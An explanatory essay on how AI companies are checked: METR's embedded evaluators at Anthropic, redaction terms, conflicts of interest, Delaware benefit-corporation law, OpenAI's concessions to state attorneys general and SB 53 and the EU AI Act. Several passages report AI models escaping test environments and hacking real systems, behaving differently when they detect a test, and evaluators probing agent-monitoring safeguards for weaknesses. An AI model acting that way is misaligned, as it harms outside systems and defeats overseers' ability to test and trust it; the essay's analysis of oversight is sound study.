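According to EconoTimes, six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and their access to its internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasizes the other major change, that Anthropic can't veto what the METR employees publish.

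Anthropic can still redact information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, and whether METR considers the redaction justified. If Anthropic removed an embarrassing test result and called it a trade secret, METR could not print the result, but it could tell readers that it disagreed with the redaction.

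The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. By then, METR had seen the private version of the risk report and extensive other data. This is the closest it has come to contradicting Anthropic on an important judgment, which is some evidence that the new terms are working.

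The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging about redactions. It looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

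That is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that thinks a race between developers is dangerous. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, because the same information is valuable to its business. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't see it, so the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic about the most important evidence.

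A neutral arbiter could improve on this without making any secrets public. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a passage belonged in a protected category, an arbiter both had accepted in advance could read it and decide.

### What an outsider's presence brings to light

The strongest evidence so far for outside checking predates the embedded team's arrival. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did.

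Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the gap themselves in August, while collecting the complete set of records they had to share with METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

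Six people can check only a small fraction of the 9.2 million transcripts by hand. If each of them read 100 a day, they would need about 42 years to read them all. Embedded evaluators will have to rely on automated searches, so it matters a great deal whether they can design their own. A search that uses Claude to look for misconduct by Claude could miss the cases that Claude fails to classify as misconduct.

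Testing a safeguard is often more practical than reading everything it has recorded. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, also found new weaknesses. The tests in the companies' system cards might not have revealed these problems, because a model can pass a test of its behavior even if the system monitoring it is easy to fool.

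Access also creates a security risk, because every outsider with a company laptop gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An AI company could cite incidents like these to limit access, and this would sometimes be justified.

### Why Gadinis thinks monitoring is the weak part

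Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) divides a company's self-regulation into making rules, applying them to particular decisions, and monitoring the results. He rates Anthropic well on the first two. It published the first safety framework, for example, and explained its decision to hold back Mythos in the spring. But he argues that the company "remains exposed on monitoring".

The argument for embedding outside evaluators in companies seems sound. Companies and their managers often hide failures, and in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew long before outsiders did. An evaluator who works among the insiders has a chance of hearing about a problem when they do.

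Gadinis also points to three warnings in Anthropic's prospectus: its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them, and the company may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. The last warning is the most serious problem for embedded evaluators. Some Enron employees knew the truth, so an evaluator with their access might have found it. But if nobody at Anthropic fully understood a piece of code that Claude had written, an evaluator with an employee's access would understand it no better.

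### The case against METR

In September, Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, but most of the objections still apply.

The most serious problem concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to follow accountants' rules on independence. An accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if they or their managers had lived with or dated the people under audit.

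METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that friendship has not silenced it, but social ties can have subtler effects. An evaluator might call a friend's work inadequate and still give the friend the benefit of the doubt on the final rating, and it would be hard to tell from METR's reviews whether this had happened. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it for conflicts of interest and publish the result. That would be cheap, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

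The second objection is that METR may have too few people. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and if five other companies asked for teams of the same size, METR would need 36 people, roughly its entire staff. METR can hire, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, but qualified people may be harder to find than money because AI companies want to hire them too.

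METR's funding also raises questions about its independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received it from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

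Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total, so METR could probably survive without it. The connection matters more as a sign that the people who care enough about AI risk to fund evaluators are often the same people who funded, founded or joined Anthropic.

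The third objection, which Gyges ranks last, may be the most important. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and METR knows this. A right to publish is worth much less to an evaluator who expects to lose access after using it. Anthropic would face bad publicity if it ended METR's access right after a critical report, but it could instead wait a few months and decline to renew the arrangement.

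*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner at ControlAI, which warns of extinction from AI, agrees that evaluators aren't independent. It adds that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. If a company may carry on until an evaluator finds a danger, a weak evaluation helps the company. This is a fair worry about the system as a whole, but it applies less to the October review in which METR criticized Anthropic for failing to show that its models were safe and did not accept the lack of proven danger as enough.

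METR hasn't always claimed to be the kind of check Gyges has in mind. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. Gyges therefore has a good case against the comparison with bank supervisors. METR's work can still be useful, because a company can learn of a mistake from someone with no power over it.

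Waiting for a perfectly independent checker could also leave some advanced models unchecked. Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, warned in 2025 that companies may use their most advanced systems internally long before the public knows about them. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is an example. An evaluator who tests only released products would never see such a model, while one working inside the company might be using it. This is the best reason to embed evaluators now, even imperfect ones, while working to make them more independent.

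### Accenture and the White House accord

Anthropic's other major evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has plenty of staff but a different conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a program led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The program will include trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

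Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, some of its colleagues at Accenture would find it much harder to sell their services.

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. AI evaluators face no such ban. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

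Using both METR and Accenture is better than using either alone because their conflicts of interest differ. METR's friendships with Anthropic's researchers give it no reason to protect Accenture's sales, and Accenture's managers are less likely to share a social circle with those researchers. If both organizations examined the same safeguard and published separately, a large difference between their findings would be a useful warning. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

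Other developers have made a looser promise. According to Anthropic, which has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarizes it, the pledge would be very hard to break, because "partner" could mean giving six people access to internal systems or allowing a week of tests on a finished model under a secrecy agreement.

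### Who pays, who appoints and who can dismiss

Besides bank examiners, financial auditors are the obvious model for embedded evaluators. The table shows how both differ from METR's position.

| Checker | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a US listed company | The company | Independent directors on its audit committee | The audit committee, with public notice | A signed opinion on the accounts |
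| US bank examiner | A regulator, often with money from fees on banks | The regulator | The regulator | Very little, because most findings are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with free use of AI companies' models | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's reports, after redactions |

METR's funding supports its independence because, unlike an auditor, it isn't paid directly by the companies it checks. But it has less protection against dismissal than bank examiners or auditors. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and a listed company that replaces its auditor has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with what the company disclosed.

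Bank examiners have far more power than METR but much less freedom to publish what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors that its depositors had known nothing about. METR could have published such a list but could not have made the bank fix anything. An evaluator that could both publish its findings and require fixes would be more useful than either METR or a bank examiner.

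Anthropic could voluntarily copy the auditors' rule by promising to announce within a few days that it had ended or reduced an evaluator's access, and by letting the evaluator publish a reply. New Hampshire similarly requires a company's benefit report to include departing benefit directors' letters explaining why they left. Anthropic could also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint and dismiss embedded evaluators, since the Trust already has a say over outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

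The Trust would not be ideal, because a critical report could reflect badly on the directors it chose. A government agency would be further removed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. An important detail will be whether a company could still remove an evaluator paid for by a government.

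## Who can act when a report is missing, false or ignored

An evaluator such as METR can tell the public that a company's report is wrong, but it can't make the company correct the report or pay a penalty. Only someone with a legal right to act can do that. At a Delaware PBC, only stockholders who own enough shares can sue over the public benefit.

### Two percent, or $2 million

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the public benefit against other interests only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

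At Anthropic, the 2% threshold is far higher than the $2 million one. The company sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or one 750,000th of the company. Two hundred people who each owned $10,000 of stock could meet the $2 million threshold and sue together.

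OpenAI Group's shares aren't listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). At that valuation, 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion, a stake only the largest investors could own.

The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold only to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. Delaware extended it to every type of action in 2020, so a small stockholder can no longer avoid it by suing in their own name.

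People outside the company have no right to sue over the balance. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they would gain from the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from Claude, therefore could not sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the interests of humanity unless they first bought $2 million of its stock. B Lab's model law is slightly broader because it lets a company's charter or bylaws give other people the right to sue. A company could give that right to a charity that represents its intended beneficiaries, though few boards seem likely to do so.

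The law is less clear on suits over the report itself. Minnesota revokes the status of a company that misses its report, but Delaware sets no penalty. Section 367 restricts only suits over the duty to balance, so read literally, a stockholder with a single share could ask a court to order a missing statement. A stockholder who received a false statement might rely on *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give stockholders false information about the company can breach their duties. The stockholder would have to show that the directors knew the statement was false, which is difficult when it consists mostly of broad goals.

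### Drakes Landing and the student lender

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, 13 years after the state created this type of company. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to students.

*Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, gives the facts of the case. Early in 2025, MPower was short of cash and risked breaking the terms of its loans. Two investment funds already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock. They offered to lend more in return for the right to convert their debt into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%. A committee of three directors hired its own advisers, looked for a better deal and then approved this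 one. Other stockholders, whose combined share would fall from 74.5% to 15%, sued the committee.

Since a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company have had to seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this duty can't apply to a public benefit corporation (PBC), because directors who had to maximize the price could not also balance it against other interests. It did not decide whether judges should review a PBC board's handling of such a sale more strictly than usual.

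The court dismissed the case under a protection in section 365. Directors satisfy their duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court read this last condition as ruling out only waste, a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing. MPower had received the money it needed.

The plaintiffs also failed to show that the directors were uninformed. They complained about the search for a better price, but the court said they needed facts suggesting that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, including the public benefit and the people the company affects.

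Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its listing, so it has clients who would welcome that conclusion, but the conclusion seems a fair reading of the decision.

The same protection would help a board that had neglected the public. Suppose some Anthropic stockholders believed that the directors had released a model without considering the danger. To get past the first stage of a lawsuit, they would need facts about what the directors knew and considered, and the benefit report is one of the few places they might find them. A report containing only broad goals would give them almost nothing to use, so the ruling gives boards a mild reason to keep the report vague. Directors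 do benefit from a careful record of their decisions, but they can keep it in private minutes.

### What listed companies put in their charters

A company can use its charter to make its commitment harder to abandon than the law requires. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) checked whether companies do this. He compared the charters of all 19 PBCs listed by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company, with those of similar ordinary companies.

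By default, owners of a simple majority of a Delaware PBC's shares can approve a charter amendment that changes the public benefit or drops the PBC status. Only four of the 19 charters required a larger majority for this. Thirteen of the other 15 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause.

Nine of the 19 had classes of shares with different voting rights, which can protect founders from investors who want to abandon the mission. This protection helps only while the founders still believe in the mission. At Anthropic, the founders' votes prevent outside investors from removing the public benefit on their own. But if the founders and the board agreed to change it, outside investors probably couldn't stop them unless the charter requires more than that agreement.

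Dammann found that charters contained stronger commitments when the law firms that helped write them had more experience listing PBCs. He concludes that practice is still developing and that regulators should wait before tightening the law. Waiting is reasonable with only 19 companies to learn from, but the pattern may not show that practice is developing, because the most committed founders may have chosen the most experienced lawyers. The group has not grown much since, as the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be.

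Even a strong charter leaves enforcement to the stockholders, who would have to pay lawyers to bring a suit for other people's benefit. Dammann points out that stockholders often lose no money when a board neglects the public benefit, so they may have no damages to claim.

### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI has to answer to state attorneys general, who don't need to own shares to act. They oversee charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI. When OpenAI wanted to become a PBC in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they obtained 20 concessions in return.

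One concession is that OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward its mission. This requirement is much stricter than section 366. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so its first public report fell due about a year later. Delaware law alone would not yet have required even a private statement by then.

The attorneys general receive more information than the public does. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission, and they can hire experts to examine the plan at OpenAI's expense. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. If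 the nonprofit's directors fail to use that power when they should, the attorneys general can intervene.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the concessions one by one in September. Although written by people who had campaigned against the restructuring, it gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on many points.

| Rating | Concessions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | OpenAI has kept its headquarters in California |
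| Presumed compliant | 8 | Executives meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | OpenAI publishes an annual report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |

"Presumed" means that no sign of a breach was found, but no proof of compliance either. Only a quarter of the concessions could be confirmed. Some of the others, such as the meetings, are private by nature, but OpenAI could easily publish the contract that defines the safety committee's powers.

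One of the five confirmed items depends on evidence from a lawsuit. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury ruled against Elon Musk in May. His suit still gave the public sworn evidence about the committee that OpenAI had not published.

The possible breach of the rule on safety decisions is the most serious. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. About 700 agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these tests. According to the review, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

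These facts suggest carelessness, but proving a breach of the concession would require showing that directors considered profit when they made a safety decision, or let others do so. The minutes might show that they considered only the mission and misjudged the danger, or that nobody told them about it. The attorneys general can ask to see the minutes, but the public can only ask OpenAI to explain in its annual report what the committee knew, as Not For Private Gain recommends.

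The paper also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so by September.

This arrangement is stronger than Delaware's default law because the attorneys general can act without first losing money. But it depends on their attention, which the next company to restructure may not get if it is less famous than OpenAI. ProMarket (2024) argued that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, and that AI companies should give outsiders powers they can use themselves.

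### California, New York and the European Union

The AI laws apply to a company whatever its legal form, so they cover Google as well as Anthropic. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union has a general AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the Act's rules for the most capable models.

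| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Public documents | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| For officials only | Safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Full safety frameworks and model reports; serious incidents |
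| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Action so far | A watchdog's allegation against OpenAI | None, as it is not yet in force | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

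The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework or doesn't follow the one it publishes. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages those risks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

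These rules make California's law much more useful than a benefit reporting law, but the penalty is tiny for the largest companies. Lévesque cites Anthropic's amended prospectus, which gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about 12 minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine. A European fine could hurt, since three percent of the same nine months' revenue is about $1 billion.

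Only the attorney general can sue for California's penalty, but SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Such an employee who knew that a company had invented a test result could tell the attorney general without the company's permission. This protection doesn't give the employee a right to tell newspapers.

New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down. The new office within the state's Department of Financial Services may matter more than the size of the fines, because companies are more likely to report when an official expects a report, as Britain's community interest companies show.

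The European law gives officials the most power to check reports but gives the public little information. Companies that follow the code send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information even if the model is safe. Officials may therefore be able to prove that a report is false when the public could not, but confidentiality rules limit what they can reveal.

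### An allegation and two possible investigations

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

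The Midas Project needed no access to OpenAI to make this allegation. It compared what the company had promised in one public document with what it reported in another. This comparison is possible only when both documents are fairly specific. But the Midas Project could not sue under SB 53. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed" and mentioned no action by the attorney general. An official might well hesitate to test a new law on an ambiguous sentence.

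The European Commission has more evidence to work with. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

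The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The drafters probably had planned trials in mind, such as a new driving system on a public road. The case could depend on whether the phrase also covers a test that reaches the real world by accident. If it doesn't, a company could be exempt from the act while its newest models are least well understood.

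Both investigations would begin with the companies' own admissions. That is a good use of disclosure, but companies may conclude that candid reporting will get them investigated. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a prompt and complete report more leniently than a late or false one.

### Why enforceable promises may shrink

Suppose one company promises in its framework to test its safeguards ten times a month and does so nine times, while another promises to test them "regularly" and does so three times. Under a law like SB 53, the first company has broken its promise and the second probably hasn't, so a careful lawyer would tell the first to promise less.

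Companies can avoid this choice by writing two documents. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk that models sabotage work or escape control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go beyond the law or differ from it. When it rewrote that policy in February 2026, it could drop the promise to pause without changing the framework that California enforces.

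OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework written for California and the EU. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to test its models and safeguards, but under the new document it only "may solicit and obtain input". The new document also omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others, while the older one also covers models used internally.

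The Midas Project made its allegation three months earlier, but the allegation may not have caused the change, because OpenAI also needed a document that fitted the European code.

OpenAI has already missed a deadline in its older framework, the Preparedness Framework, which it had promised to update before any model reached the critical level. By September it had designated its Astra model as critical for cybersecurity but had not published the update. OpenAI did not ignore the danger, since it had announced new safeguards and slowed its training, and it later shelved the model's release. But if the attorney general can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, nobody can penalize OpenAI for missing a deadline in the Preparedness Framework.

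There is a reasonable case for two documents. A company can experiment with an ambitious policy, admit mistakes and revise it quickly if it doesn't risk a violation with every sentence. With only one document, it might publish just the minimum. However, readers need to know which document contains a promise, and few customers will compare the two.

SB 53's rule on false statements partly closes this gap, because it also covers statements outside the compliance framework. If a company wrote in a voluntary risk report that its biology filters covered all traffic when it knew they didn't, the attorney general could sue. The rule would not help with voluntary promises that a company made sincerely and later withdrew. The European approach is stronger for those, because officials and outside experts wrote the code's commitments and a company that signs can't quietly leave some out. A company can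 refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it then has to find another way to show that it complies with the act.

### When investors can sue

Investors have better legal tools than the public if a false statement costs them money. Dammann explains that Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company strictly liable for material misstatements or omissions in the registration statement for its shares, so investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The rule is weaker when a company lists existing shares directly without a conventional offering, as two of the 19 PBCs in Dammann's study did. Anthropic sold its shares in a conventional offering, so the rule covers its prospectus.

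Suppose an investor bought 1,000 of those shares at $83, and the price fell to $70 after news that the prospectus contained a false figure about the monitoring of AI agents. The investor could claim up to $13,000, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. If the price had not moved, the investor could claim nothing, even if the false figure had hidden a serious danger to the public.

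Investors can sue over false statements in benefit reports and system cards under the general rule against securities fraud, but they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no sensible investor relies on. For example, Anthropic's claim that defenders found more than 33,000 serious software flaws with Claude could support a lawsuit if the company knew it was false, but its goal of helping every person to pursue a good life is too vague to support one.

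Companies also protect themselves with warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who had read that would struggle to argue that Anthropic hid the possibility. But a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that outsiders could misuse people's data. The investors alleged that Facebook knew this had already happened. The same argument could apply to an AI company that warns its safeguards might fail when it knows they already have.

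### Does the legal form restrain anyone?

Lévesque thinks that leading AI companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" mainly because training and running AI models is so expensive that they have to keep raising funds. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite its large revenue. A board that repeatedly put the company's mission first might find investors unwilling to pay for the next model.

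The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* adds that the pressure may not come mainly from shareholders. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the company's employees and Microsoft, an investor that also supplied its computing power, got him reinstated. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but that right gave it little power if the staff were ready to leave, and a law that protects directors from stockholders' lawsuits can't stop employees from resigning.

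The opposing view is that the benefit corporation form was meant to protect directors who choose to put the mission first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic became a PBC so that its board could pursue the public's interests alongside its investors'. *Drakes Landing* confirms that directors have this protection even when control of the company is for sale. Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's contract also supports this view.

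Lévesque seems right that the benefit corporation form doesn't compel anyone to resist the market, but "all" is too strong. One refused contract casts doubt on it, though the refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers. These motives are hard to separate because Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together. If the company must lead the market to lead on safety, almost any profitable decision can count as serving the mission.

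The strongest evidence would be a list of decisions in which the board knowingly gave up money for the public benefit, with an estimate of how much. Directors are best placed to write this list, and under *Drakes Landing* they would face little legal risk in doing so, but neither section 366 nor SB 53 requires them to write it.
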